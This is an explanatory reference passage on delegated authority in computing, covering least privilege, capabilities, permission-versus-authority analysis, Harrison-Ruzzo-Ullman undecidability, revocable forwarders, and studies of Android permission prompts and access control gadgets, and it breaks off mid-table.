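# Delegated authority in systems of many programs: what a user grants and what the software in between does

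## How programs come to act for a user

In computing, delegated authority is the power of a program to act on files, accounts and services on behalf of someone, usually the person who started it. Nearly all computer use depends on it. When someone clicks "Save" in a word processor, the program sends a write request to the operating system, which passes it to the disk's driver. Paying for a taxi by phone sets off requests among the taxi firm's app, a payment company and a bank. Such programs are intermediaries between the user and what the user wants to affect.

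Engineers have studied this subject since the 1960s as protection and access control, at first for large shared computers. An intermediary program needs some power over the user's resources to be useful, and users mostly grant that power before anyone knows what the program will need on a given day. What the user wants, what the program's author built it to do and what the system lets it do are therefore separate matters, and different people decide them at different times.

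### One request and the programs behind it

A user might tell a mail assistant to save this month's invoices as PDFs in one folder. The assistant searches her mailbox, picks out the messages that look like invoices and sends each one to another company's file converter. The converter returns a PDF, which the assistant sends to a third company's storage service, and that service writes it into the folder. When she installed the assistant months earlier, the user clicked "Allow" once to let it read, move, delete and send mail throughout her mailbox, and again to let it read and write everything in her storage account.

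Each click was a *grant*, the act by which a user gives a program the right to do something. The grants gave the assistant *permissions*, the things the system's rules let it do directly to an object such as a message or a folder. Permissions differ by operation as well as by object. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates this with an airline. A reservation clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, while the boarding staff may also print the passenger list for their own flights. The airline may want to keep the list from the clerk so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

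A *principal* is the person, organisation or program in whose name a program requests an action or a system checks one. When the assistant delivers a PDF, the storage service looks up the user's account, so the user is the principal even though she did not contact the service herself. *Practical Principles for Computer Security* assigns this check to a guard, which is software placed in front of the object being accessed. The guard must establish who made the request (authentication) and who may do what to the object (authorization). According to *Authentication Is Largely Solved, Authorization Isn't* (2026), authorization is the harder problem, and it is more pressing now that agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions, read calendars, spend money and send mail for people.

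*Authority* is wider than permission because it covers every effect a program can cause, directly or through other programs that act on its requests. The converter has no permission on the user's storage account, but the assistant files whatever the converter returns, so the converter has authority over what ends up in the folder. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, works out the distinction between permission and authority formally.

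*Delegation* means passing a right to someone else, who then uses it. The user delegates to the assistant, which delegates part of the job to the converter and the storage service. This sequence is a *delegation chain*. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, separates delegation from impersonation. Its example is a night club that admits anyone who knows a personal secret code. If a member tells a friend the code, the member cannot shut the friend out again without changing it for both of them, and the doorman cannot tell which of them came. In a true delegation, according to the report, the giver can revoke the delegated right separately, and there is a trace of who used it. If the user had typed her mail password into the assistant, she would have set up an impersonation.

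### Why a card game can read the mail

On a desktop computer, the grant has traditionally been even wider, and it takes effect without the user clicking to approve it. When a person logs in, the operating system opens a session under that person's account, and every program the person starts runs under the account's name. To open a file, a program gives the system the file's name. The system checks the file's access control list, which records who may do what to it, and opens the file if the list gives the account permission. It does not check which program made the request or why. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) uses Microsoft Word as an example. When the user clicks "Save", the system confirms that the user may write to the document, but it cannot tell whether the user asked for that particular write.

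*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term *ambient authority* for permissions that apply to whatever a program does, without the program specifying which one it is using. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through.

*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) gives the best-known example of a program with more rights than it needs, the card game Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive the clicks and key presses that the player aims at it, and write to one file that the player picks for the score. With only those rights, a corrupted copy could refuse to play or lie about the score. But a copy that runs in the ordinary way has all the player's rights, so it can delete any file the player can delete, search the player's mail for something to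 sell, or install a back door and send spam from the machine. The operating system's own rules allow every step. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro concede that Solitaire itself probably does none of this. They worry more about a bug that lets an outsider take over the game, because the outsider then gets all the game's rights, however honest the game's author was.

Systems are designed this way partly for historical reasons. Early shared machines had to protect users from one another, and Saltzer and Schroeder report that most of the first commercial ones did little more than isolate each user, sometimes with a public library of files. That design treats a program's actions as the user's own. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro write that conventional systems assume a program is "a perfectly faithful extension" of the intent of the person who runs it, even though that person did not write the program (or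 the spreadsheet with macros that it has just opened).

Programs also come to act for users partly because access control lists need upkeep. Somebody has to keep the names on a list current. Programs start and stop all day, whereas accounts change rarely and stand for people an administrator can know. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue that this pushes designers towards one entry per account instead of one per running program.

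The alternatives available in 2005 were also poor. A user could run Solitaire as an applet, a small program with almost no rights, but the applet could not even offer to save the score. A sandbox confines a program to a list of rights fixed at launch, so somebody has to write the list before it is clear which rights the program needs. A system that asks the user about each additional right shows her too many dialog boxes.

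The claim that all widely deployed operating systems give a program its user's full rights dates from that year and now needs some correction. Phone systems commonly treat each app as a separate principal, as Habitat Chronicles notes, though they still use access lists to decide what each app may do. On the desktop, Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which Windows gives an agent an account separate from the user's. The agent can request access to six common folders in the user's profile, including Documents and Downloads, and later preview builds ask for the user's consent by default. This grant is much narrower than Solitaire's, but it is still made by folder, and a folder such as Documents holds far more than most single tasks require.

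### Least authority

The standard remedy is a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder named *least privilege* in their 1975 tutorial: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Saltzer had published a version the year before in an article on Multics, an early shared system whose builders put unusual effort into security. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces how the five principles in that article grew into the tutorial's eight. The earlier wording of least privilege, which Seamons (2017) reproduces in lecture slides, covered every program but only "privileged" users.

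Saltzer and Schroeder support the principle of least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that it reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes improper uses less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. They don't treat any of their eight principles as an absolute rule, but they consider a violation a symptom of possible trouble that deserves a careful look.

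"Privilege" in their sentence could mean either permission or authority in the wider sense above, and Miller and Shapiro find the text unclear on this. The later term *least authority* uses the wider sense: a program should hold only the authority that its present task needs, including what it can bring about through other programs. The right amount changes while the program runs. Solitaire, for example, needs to write to a file only when the player saves a score.

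How few rights a program needs depends on *designation*, the way someone says which object is meant. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy the file foo.txt into bar.txt. In "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the program cp receives two names and opens the files itself. Since the user might name any file she can open, cp must already have the right to open them all. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell (the program that reads typed commands) opens the two files first and gives the program cat two open connections to them, which are all cat needs for this job. In practice, Unix gives both programs all the user's rights, though only cp needs them.

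An open connection of this kind comes close to a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both designates an object and permits its use. Miller and Shapiro credit the model to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. A file name is not a capability, because anyone can type any name. The system must therefore decide separately who may use a name, usually long before the purpose of that use is known.

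For the invoice task, least authority would ideally let the assistant only read this month's invoices, send them to the converter and create new files in one folder. But the assistant has to read some other messages to find the invoices, so even a well-fitted grant lets it see private mail while it is connected to an outside company. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro found the same problem in ordinary mail programs, which they call the worst case among the programs that normal users run. Least authority would still remove a great deal. The assistant can now delete messages, send mail to the user's contacts and read the rest of her storage account, and the task requires none of these.

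### Three questions about any action

Three yes/no questions about an action make it easier to discuss the gap between the task and the grant. Did the user want it? Did the program's *author*, meaning whoever wrote the program or decides what it is for, intend the program to do it? Do the permissions allow it? The answers can combine in eight ways, and the mail assistant can illustrate each one. The table is original to this reference.

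| User wanted it | Author meant it | Permissions allow it | What the assistant does or tries to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Saves this month's electricity bill as a PDF in the chosen folder |
| Yes | Yes | No | Tries to save a PDF after the user's grant for the storage account has expired |
| Yes | No | Yes | Saves a genuine invoice from the spam folder, which the author meant the search to skip and a bug lets in |
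| Yes | No | No | Tries to fetch an invoice from a supplier's website, with no function for this and no login |
| No | Yes | Yes | Sends data about the user's habits to the author |
| No | Yes | No | Tries to copy the user's phone contacts for the author's marketing, which neither grant covers |
| No | No | Yes | Deletes the whole mailbox |
| No | No | No | Tries to pay the invoices from the user's bank account |

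The access check on the mailbox or the folder depends only on the third question. It allows the usage data and the deletion as well as the electricity bill, and it blocks both the expired upload and the attempt to access the bank account.

Of the two unwanted actions that get through, deleting the mailbox is easier to prevent than sending out the usage data. Nobody wants the mailbox deleted, and the task doesn't require the right to delete, so the grant could leave that right out. The usage data leaves over the same internet connection that carries invoices to the converter. Cutting the connection would stop both, so the system would need a finer rule about which companies the assistant may contact, and the assistant's author has a reason to oppose such a rule.

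The author's column can also change while the action stays the same. Theft of the player's mail belongs with the usage data if Solitaire's author planned from the start to sell it, and with the deleted mailbox if an attacker got in through a bug, but the guard receives the same request in both cases.

The table makes the answers look more clear-cut than they are. The invoice example involves three programs and at least three authors, but the table counts only the assistant's author. The user's column is even less certain, because a user often has no settled view of an action. She may never have considered whether a receipt counts as an invoice, whether "this month" refers to the date on the bill or the day it arrived, or whether the converter may keep a copy for an hour, and she has no way to judge some of these things. Much of what software does is internal housekeeping, such as changes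 to a configuration file, which programmers work hard to keep out of sight; Habitat Chronicles suggests that a program's behaviour reflects its programmers' intentions more often than its user's. A "no" in the first column therefore covers actions the user would forbid if asked, and also a much larger number on which she has no opinion.

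## What a program is meant to do and what it is able to do

An access check depends only on permissions, but nobody can tell from a list of permissions what a program can bring about. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice may read /etc/passwd, the file that lists the accounts on a Unix machine, and may send messages to Bob. Bob has no permission to access the file. If Alice reads the file and sends Bob copies, Bob gets the contents without either program breaking the system's rules.

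Bob has authority to read the file because Alice has permission to read it, has permission to talk to Bob, and passes the text on. The system records the two permissions, but what Alice does with them depends on Alice's code, so an administrator will not find it in the records. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), changes the example so that Alice has permission to write to the file and writes whatever Bob asks. Bob can then alter the file without ever having permission to access it.

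Alan Karp gives the example of a public website in *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), a mailing-list thread about the words "permission" and "authority". Only the administrator and the web server may read the file that holds the home page, so judging by permissions alone, secrets would be safe there. But the server shows the contents to anyone who requests the page. Karp adds that a caller's authority changes whenever the program it calls starts to behave differently, even if no permissions change.

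### Two bounds on what can happen

Anyone can check whether Bob has permission on the file now, but whether he will ever have authority over it depends on what every program between him and the file will do, and in general nobody can predict that. Analysts therefore use a *bound*, a set of effects that includes everything that can happen and may include some things that can't. They can use the bound to rule out an effect, but not to confirm that one is possible.

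The *arrangement-only bound* is based on the current permissions and the rules for passing them on. It assumes that every program, including Alice, is hostile and will do anything the rules allow. It can be computed by drawing the graph of permissions and following the arrows.

This works especially well in a capability system, because all access in such a system comes from earlier access. If Bob and a third program, Carol, already exist and Bob has no reference to Carol, then Bob can get one only from a program that can reach both of them and passes him that reference. Two groups of programs with no link between them therefore stay separate permanently.

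The *partially behavioural bound* uses the same graph but treats the behaviour of some programs as known, usually because someone has checked their code. It still assumes the rest are hostile. This bound is tighter because it can exclude effects that the permissions allow but the checked programs never produce.

Miller's thesis arranges these sets in order, where ⊆ means "is contained in":

current permissions ⊆ eventual permissions ⊆ eventual authority ⊆ behavioural bound ⊆ arrangement-only bound

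Miller considers the first two unsafe as a basis for decisions because they miss relays such as Alice. Eventual authority would be the exact answer, but it is intractable. The arrangement-only bound is safe and easy to compute, but using it means rejecting many harmless set-ups. He prefers the behavioural bound, the smallest of these sets that is both safe and tractable, although it is safe only if the checked programs behave as the analyst believes.

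Miller's definitions were in prose. In *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, including Miller, proposed precise ones based on a small object-oriented calculus, a miniature programming language with exact rules for what each step of a program does. They defined the current, eventual, behavioural and topological bounds ("topological" is the thesis's word for arrangement-only) and explained how they relate. This settles what the terms mean for programs in the calculus, but finding a behavioural bound on a real program still requires finding out how that program behaves.

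### Relays and accomplices

The arrangement-only bound goes back to Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979). The paper uses the Take-Grant model, a graph of active parties, such as users, and passive objects, such as files. The graph's arrows represent the rights to read, write, take rights from another party and grant rights to another party. Earlier work on the model could show whether a user might acquire the right to read a file, but a user who could not acquire that right might still learn what the file contained.

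In Bishop and Snyder's example, two users, Baker and Charlie, can both read and write a shared mailbox file. Charlie copies a private file into it at Baker's request, and Baker reads the copy. Baker never gets a right to the original, and the copy may be incomplete and won't show later changes. Bishop and Snyder call this a *de facto* acquisition. In a *de jure* acquisition, a user obtains the information by using a right of their own. The two can also combine. A third user, Abel, who has the right to take Baker's rights, takes the right to read the mailbox and reads the copy too, although Charlie may have meant it only for Baker.

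Four rules describe the relays, each with three parties in a row:

- *Post*: one party writes to the middle one and another reads from it, as with the mailbox.
- *Pass*: the middle party reads from one side and writes to the other.
- *Spy*: one party reads from a second, which reads from a third.
- *Find*: one party writes to a second, which writes to a third.

Bishop and Snyder then prove exactly when such relays can bring the contents of q to p. Either p may read q directly, or a chain of read and write arrows joins them. Each link must carry information towards p, and the party that reads or writes must be active. Two files next to each other in the chain therefore block the flow, since neither can copy the other. A computer can test the condition in time proportional to the size of the graph, even when users also take and grant rights.

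Miller and Shapiro equate their arrangement-only bound on permission with the de jure analysis and their arrangement-only bound on authority with the de facto one. Bishop and Snyder's paper also contains a less direct precursor of the behavioural bound. They assume that everybody cooperates in a leak, which they concede is prudent but perhaps not very realistic, and they suggest two ways to relax this assumption. An analyst could assume that the owners of the information refuse to help while everyone else cooperates, or could count how many accomplices a leak requires, on the view that a large conspiracy is harder to assemble. Bishop later defined "theft of information" in this model, with exact conditions for it and bounds on the number of parties involved (*Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, 1988).

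These refinements concern which programs take part, but Miller and Shapiro also want to take into account what those programs do. Miller credits a later tool, SCOLL, with extending the Take-Grant framework to compute behavioural bounds.

### What Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that a certain safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. As Miller and Shapiro point out, this well-known theorem does not rule out ever computing a bound on who will get which permissions, though readers often think it does.

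The 1976 model uses a matrix with a row for each active party and a column for each object, and each cell lists the party's rights to the object. Commands check whether certain rights are present and, if so, can add or delete rights, or create or destroy parties and objects. The safety question is whether, from a given starting matrix, some sequence of commands can put a particular right into a cell that lacked it.

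The proof shows that such a matrix can imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. A chain of parties, each owning the next, represents the machine's tape, with one party for each cell. A party's rights to itself represent the symbol in its cell and, in one cell, the machine's current state. Commands carry out the machine's moves and create new parties when it needs more tape. One right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state.

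So no single algorithm works for all protection systems. There are even particular systems for which no algorithm can handle every starting matrix. But other systems have perfectly good algorithms, and Harrison and colleagues say so themselves. They compare the matter to ambiguity in grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people prove particular programming languages unambiguous all the time. They also give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, while conceding that such systems are too restricted to be interesting. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a faulty assumption in the original proof about how hard this restricted case is, and corrected it.)

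If commands cannot create anything, safety becomes decidable but can still take a great deal of computation. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which safety can be decided in time proportional to the system's size. This was the Take-Grant model, which Bishop and Snyder later extended. Decidability therefore depends on which rules for passing on permissions the designer chooses, and Miller and Shapiro remark that it is depressingly easy to choose rules that make safety undecidable.

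Miller and Shapiro also complain that thirty years of formal work had implicitly treated all programs as hostile, which is a little too sweeping. Harrison and colleagues tell the analyst to delete "reliable" parties from the matrix before testing it, because otherwise the owner of a file, who can always give rights away, would make every system look unsafe. But deletion crudely assumes that a party will never pass on the right, so it cannot represent a program that relays some requests and refuses others.

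### Can the user's mail reach the network?

As the user first set up the invoice task, the assistant has permission to read her mailbox and to call a converter that belongs to another company, so any message in the mailbox can leave her computer.

Suppose she replaces the outside companies with programs of her own. A local converter makes the PDFs, and the folder is on her disk. An update checker asks the converter for its version number and looks on the internet for a newer one. Suppose also that each program has only the permissions in this diagram, which an ordinary desktop would not ensure:

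```
mailbox <--reads-- assistant --calls--> converter <--calls-- update checker --uses--> network
                       |
                       +--writes--> folder
```

Each arrow starts at the program that holds the permission. Information travels against a "reads" arrow and along a "writes" arrow. It travels both ways along a "calls" arrow, because a call sends a request and returns a reply.

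Under the arrangement-only bound, the assistant can read a private message and put it in a request to the converter. The converter can include the message in a reply to the update checker, which can send it out. The message might therefore leak. Before the user installed the update checker, it could not have leaked, and she could have known that without anyone reading the code.

Suppose a programmer reads the converter's code and finds that it answers the version request with a fixed number, whatever files it has converted. The assistant and the update checker still count as hostile. Mail can get into the converter but can't affect the number the update checker receives, so under the partially behavioural bound the answer is "no".

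Next, the user lets the update checker make backups, which requires permission to read the folder. The assistant can write private mail into the folder, and the update checker can then read it and send it out. This is Bishop and Snyder's *post* rule. The converter's correct behaviour doesn't prevent this, because the new path bypasses the converter. Both bounds now give "maybe". For a tighter answer, somebody would have to check the assistant as well, and even then whatever it properly files in the folder could leave the computer.

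Letting the update checker install new versions of the converter would do as much harm without opening a new path, because the code that runs may no longer be the code that the programmer read.

| Permissions | Every program hostile | Converter's code checked |
|---|---|---|
| Update checker not installed | No | No |
| Update checker may call the converter | Maybe | No |
| It may also read the folder | Maybe | Maybe |
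| It may replace the converter's code, but not read the folder | Maybe | Maybe |

A "no" in this table does not rule out covert channels, which Miller and Shapiro leave out. A covert channel is a way of signalling that was not meant for communication. For example, a hostile assistant could keep the converter busy in a pattern, and the update checker could recover a message by timing the converter's replies.

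### A program that acts as a limit

The checked converter keeps mail from the update checker as a side effect of its design. Programmers also write programs solely to restrict other programs. The classic example is the revocable forwarder, which Redell described in 1974 and which Miller and Shapiro call the Caretaker.

Suppose Alice wants Bob to use Carol, but only for a while. A reference to Carol would give Bob full access permanently, so Alice instead creates two small programs that share an on/off setting. One, the forwarder, relays every request it receives to Carol while the setting is on, and Alice gives Bob a reference to it. The other is a switch, which Alice keeps. When Alice turns it off, Bob's requests stop reaching Carol. In the 2003 version, this is permanent because the forwarder loses its reference to Carol, but the version in Miller's thesis can be turned on again. Other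 forwarders relay only certain requests. The mail assistant, for instance, could hold one that relays requests to read and drops requests to delete or send.

Several researchers had argued that capability systems cannot revoke access at all. If only permissions are considered, they have a point, though an odd one, because Bob never had permission on Carol to revoke, and he still has permission on the forwarder. Karger and Herbert had proposed in 1984 to give security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro point out that a list of permissions on Carol would omit Bob, even while the forwarder was relaying his requests, because Alice had followed good practice and given him a forwarder instead of direct access.

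The arrangement-only bound errs in the other direction because it includes the possibility that the forwarder gives Bob a direct reference to Carol, which Alice built the forwarder to prevent. Only someone who knows how the forwarder behaves can rule that out.

Knowing the forwarder is not quite enough, either. Miller and Shapiro mention in a footnote that the simple version works only if Carol never gives clients a direct reference to itself. A storage service that answered a request with a permanent link to the folder would defeat the forwarder, because the link would still work after the user turned the switch off.

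### Whose mistakes can do harm

Alice's plan therefore depends on both the forwarder's behaviour and Carol's. In Miller's terms, a program *relies upon* another if its own correct behaviour is allowed to depend on the other's, and its *reliance set* contains everything it relies upon. He avoids the word "trust" because reliance is a matter of fact. If a fault in one program can make another go wrong, the second is vulnerable whether or not anyone trusted the first.

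Every program's reliance set includes the platform it runs on, meaning the operating system or language that enforces the rules. On a company's centrally managed computers, the set also includes the administrators and their accounts.

A program's reliance set can also include strangers. Suppose the invoice converter serves many customers, and one of them can send it a malformed file that corrupts everyone's PDFs. The mail assistant relies on the converter, so it also relies on that customer. It avoids this only if the converter gives its well-behaved customers correct service whatever the others do, which Miller calls *defensive correctness*. He also defines a weaker property, *defensive consistency*, under which a bad customer may stop the service but can't make it give wrong results to others. Miller thinks this is often adequate, because people notice when a service stops, while wrong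 results can go unnoticed for a long time.

The ordinary desktop does badly by this measure. Programs that run under one account, such as a mail program and Solitaire, can corrupt one another through the files and other components they share, so each is in the reliance set of all the others.

Different parties can analyse the same graph with different reliance sets. In one of Miller and Shapiro's examples, Cassie gives a program called Q a channel through which it can send numbers but receive nothing. Q then puts a revocable forwarder in front of the channel for a helper program that may have bugs. To enforce her one-way rule, Cassie relies on the channel's code and treats Q, the forwarder and the helper together as hostile. Q's policy relies on the forwarder but does not need to rely on the channel. Both restrictions hold at once, and each can be set up without knowledge of the other.

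### Limits or checked code

A conclusion drawn only from permissions holds almost regardless of what happens inside the programs, even if a program's author is dishonest or an attacker takes over a program through a bug. But permissions alone would make the revocable forwarder look as unsafe as the thief, and on a desktop where every program can open every file, the answer to nearly every question is "maybe".

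Counting on a program's behaviour gives finer answers, but those answers are only as reliable as the check behind them. Redell's forwarder takes about twenty lines in Miller's thesis, so a careful reader can be fairly sure of it. The converter is harder to check. The programmer has to show only that its version number never depends on anyone's mail, not that it makes good PDFs, but even this narrow property may depend on a great deal of code. Miller points out that in the language C, a faulty write anywhere in a program can corrupt any other part of it, so the check of a converter written in C has to cover all of it, including the code that opens attachments from strangers. A language that protects parts of a program from one another lets the programmer check less code. This kind of check doesn't work for a language-model agent, because nobody can tell from its code how it will behave.

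Miller and Shapiro recommend using the arrangement-only analysis for potential adversaries and considering behaviour for the few programs that the analyst has reason to understand. A designer can also rearrange the permissions so that less depends on behaviour. In the invoice example, the installer could write the converter's version number into a small file that the update checker may read but that neither the assistant nor the converter may change. The update checker would no longer need to call the converter, and without permission to read the invoice folder it would have no path to the mail, whatever the converter's code does.

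## How a user's wish becomes a permission

On a phone or a personal computer, it is mostly the user who decides which permissions a program gets, but she has a task in mind rather than a list of permissions. Systems turn the task into a grant in three main ways. They show her a list when she installs the program, ask her questions while it runs, or treat something she does anyway, such as choosing a file, as the grant.

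### Lists accepted before the task is known

An image editor may have to open any photograph the user owns, so the list of permissions she accepts at installation has to cover all of them, although on most days she edits only one. A sandbox policy fixed in advance has the same defect. As Yee explains in *Aligning Security and Usability* (2004), it has to be loose enough for every situation and fits none of them closely.

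A list could still be useful as a warning if users read it and turned down programs that required too much access. Android relied on this in its early years. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions, and developers declared the ones their app needed. After pressing "Download", the user saw a page with the app's permissions grouped under large headings. She could accept them all or cancel the installation.

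In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether people noticed and understood this page. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements, and 17.5% reported looking at permissions the last time they installed an app. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched 25 other users find and install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security. They excluded one person who had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew the page listed them, and ten didn't know that it did. Two of those last ten thought the page contained legal terms.

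The survey also asked each person three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The scoring was strict. Respondents had to tick every correct choice and no wrong one, and about half of the answers contained at least one correct choice. Users were hardly to blame for some of the errors. The permission to call phone numbers appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card (27) as thought it let an app place calls (30). The researchers discovered only after writing the camera question that any app could view and edit the photo library without any permission.

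Felt and colleagues consider the system neither a total success nor a complete failure. About a fifth of the 25 people they interviewed knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. They suggest these people could warn others through app reviews, which 22 of the 25 read. Reviews might expose an app that requests an outrageous permission. They help much less when an app's permissions are reasonable on some days and excessive on others, because the permission list is the same every day.

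Some participants also paid less attention over time. Three of the ten people who knew about the page but didn't look at it said they used to. Another participant had once worried about the location permission, but so many apps requested it that she gradually stopped worrying.

### Questions while the program runs

A prompt at the moment of use has an advantage over a list because the user can see what she is doing when the program requests the data. The iPhone already partly worked this way, prompting the user the first time an app requested her location, contacts or photos. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) investigated when such prompts would be worth showing on Android. It treats a privacy violation as a use of personal information that defies the user's expectations, a view it credits to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.

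Researchers gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for resources that permissions protect. They also took screenshots at random moments when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, such as those for reading text messages or the phone's location. At the end of the week, the participants looked at their own screenshots, learned what the app had been accessing, and said whether they would have prevented it.

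The 36 people would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%, and 30 of them would have blocked at least one. In about half of these cases, they thought the app didn't need the data for its job. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one of them wrote. They objected to 43% of requests from apps that were out of sight and 29% of those from apps on the screen.

People gave these answers afterwards, with an explanation in front of them, and some of their objections were probably mistaken, because an app can need data for a reason its user can't see. For the requests they wanted to block, participants had correctly guessed from the screenshot what the app was accessing only 24% of the time.

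Android could not simply have asked the user about every request. Each phone had 5,111 requests a day, or one every 17 seconds, even if we count only those that actually exposed a location, text messages or browser history, or that sent a text message.

Asking only the first time has a different problem. A user may be happy for a map to know her location while she is looking at it, but her one answer also covers the hours when the phone is in her pocket. About three quarters of all the logged requests came when nothing on the phone indicated that the app was running, and 60% came with the screen off. (The most common ones merely checked for a network connection, so the share that matters for privacy is smaller than this sounds.)

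Wijesekera and colleagues would rather have the phone ask only when a request is likely to surprise the user. Their statistical model predicted which requests a participant would block, based on the app, whether it was visible, and who the participant was. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.7 with the screen on and 0.8 with the screen off. People differed a great deal, and standard privacy questionnaires didn't predict how, so a phone would have to learn each user's preferences from her answers. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) extends this with a model that infers when circumstances have changed and repeats the question only then. This would spare the user many interruptions, but the phone would then grant most permissions by predicting what she would have said.

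Android switched to prompts with version 6 in 2015. Apps now request sensitive permissions, such as camera or location access, while they run, and a user can refuse one and keep the app. Internet access and other permissions that Google considers low-risk still come with installation. Version 10 let users share their location only while an app is in use. Version 11 added the option to grant a permission only once and began withdrawing permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for months. The screen that Felt and colleagues studied is therefore gone, and the newer choices address much of the difference between visible and invisible use. They still don't restrict purpose, so a weather app that is allowed to use the location while open can use it for advertising as well as for the forecast.

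Coding agents have brought permission prompts to the desktop in a form that is harder to judge. A programmer who tells an agent to repair a failing test may soon have to let it edit a file, run the tests and install a library. The prompt shows her a command, but what "run the tests" does depends on the code in the project, some of which the agent may have just written. She can read the prompt carefully and still not know what she is approving. Agents also commonly offer to remember her answer for later uses of the same command, and if she accepts, she is again relying on a list of permissions agreed in advance.

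The usual worry about these prompts is *approval fatigue*, in which people who nearly always say yes stop reading them. The share of prompts that users approve is weak evidence for it by itself. A rate near 100% could mean that nobody reads the prompts, or that most of them are for actions the user has just requested. The phone studies don't provide a baseline, because a phone app often acts without any recent instruction, while a coding agent usually has one. A more informative measure would be how often users approve a step that they would have refused if they had read the prompt. A developer could measure this by planting such steps among the real ones.

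### Choosing a file as the grant

Both lists and prompts make the user express her wish twice, once to the program and once to the permission system. The two Unix commands from the start of this reference show how a system can avoid this. When a user types "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the following happens:

1. The shell starts cp and passes it two strings, "foo.txt" and "bar.txt".
2. cp requests that the operating system open the files with those names, one for reading and one for writing.
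3. The operating system looks up the names among the user's files, checks her account's permissions and opens both.
4. cp copies the contents across.

Because cp opens the files itself, it needs the right to open every file she might name. For "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the steps are different:

1. The shell treats the two arrows as instructions to itself. It opens foo.txt for reading and bar.txt for writing, using the user's rights.
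2. It starts cat and hands over the two open files, which cat knows only by number.
3. cat reads from one and writes to the other.

Miller and Shapiro compare cat's case with calling a function in a programming language, where the caller works out what each name refers to before the function runs. The user types the same two names in both cases, but the shell looks them up for cat, while cp looks them up itself. This difference depends on the form of the command rather than the program, since "cat foo.txt" without the arrow makes cat open the file by name, just as cp does. When the shell looks up the names, only the shell needs the user's full rights.

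Most people choose files in a dialog box instead of typing names. Usually, the dialog returns the name of the chosen file, and the application then opens it with the user's rights over the whole disk. Yee proposes that the dialog return the open file itself, which would not change what the user does. An application would start with access to only its own program files and some scratch space, and would get other files only when the user picked them in the dialog or dropped their icons on its window.

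Miller and colleagues describe two working systems of this kind. CapDesk was a desktop and browser that ran applications written for it in the language E. Polaris, a prototype from HP Labs, ran existing Windows programs, each in a separate account that could open almost nothing. When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet or chose it in the file dialog, Polaris gave Excel's account the right to edit that one file. Miller and colleagues report that Polaris users regularly left macros switched on, because a hostile spreadsheet could no longer reach their other documents.

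The same paper describes limits in both systems. CapDesk needed all the user's rights to hand out parts of them, so a flaw in CapDesk exposed all of those rights. Any program she started outside CapDesk still ran with her full rights. Polaris couldn't divide rights inside Excel, where every macro and library could change whichever file was open.

Yee calls this approach *security by designation* and contrasts it with *security by admonition*, which covers warnings and prompts. When a program prompts the user, she has to work out the reason for the request, but she already knows the reason when she starts the exchange herself by designating something. Yee advises designers who are tempted to add the question "Is this action acceptable?" to find out how the user originally specified the action, and to move that step into software she can rely on. For e-mail, the system's address book could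 give a program permission to write only to the person she selects, so a worm that arrived as an attachment would be unable to send itself to anyone.

The general principles go back to Yee's *User Interaction Design for Secure Systems* (2002). As he worded them in a later chapter for O'Reilly, the most comfortable way to do a task should be the one that grants the least authority, and programs should receive authority only when the user acts to indicate consent. Under the 2002 paper's principles, the user must also be able to see what each program can do and take rights back. A file dialog by itself provides neither ability. After a month of opening files in an editor, she may not remember which ones the editor can still access.

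### Buttons that belong to the system

People don't pick a camera or a location by hand the way they pick a file. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to such things with *access control gadgets*, which are buttons that appear inside an app but belong to the system.

To let the user take a photo, the app reserves a place on its screen for the camera gadget, a button that the system draws. The system keeps the button fully visible so that the app can't hide or disguise it to steal a click (clickjacking). When the user presses it, the system checks that the press came from a real input device. A small program that alone controls the camera then takes the picture and hands it to the app. The app gets one picture and no right to use the camera, so it can't take another later on its own. For video, access lasts until the user stops the recording.

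To find out how much existing software could work this way, Roesner and colleagues went through the menus of 100 popular Android apps and judged what each kind of access required.

| What the access required | Number of accesses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An act by the user at the time | 89 (62%) | Taking a photo |
| A schedule that the user could set | 11 (8%) | Checking the location for a weather report |
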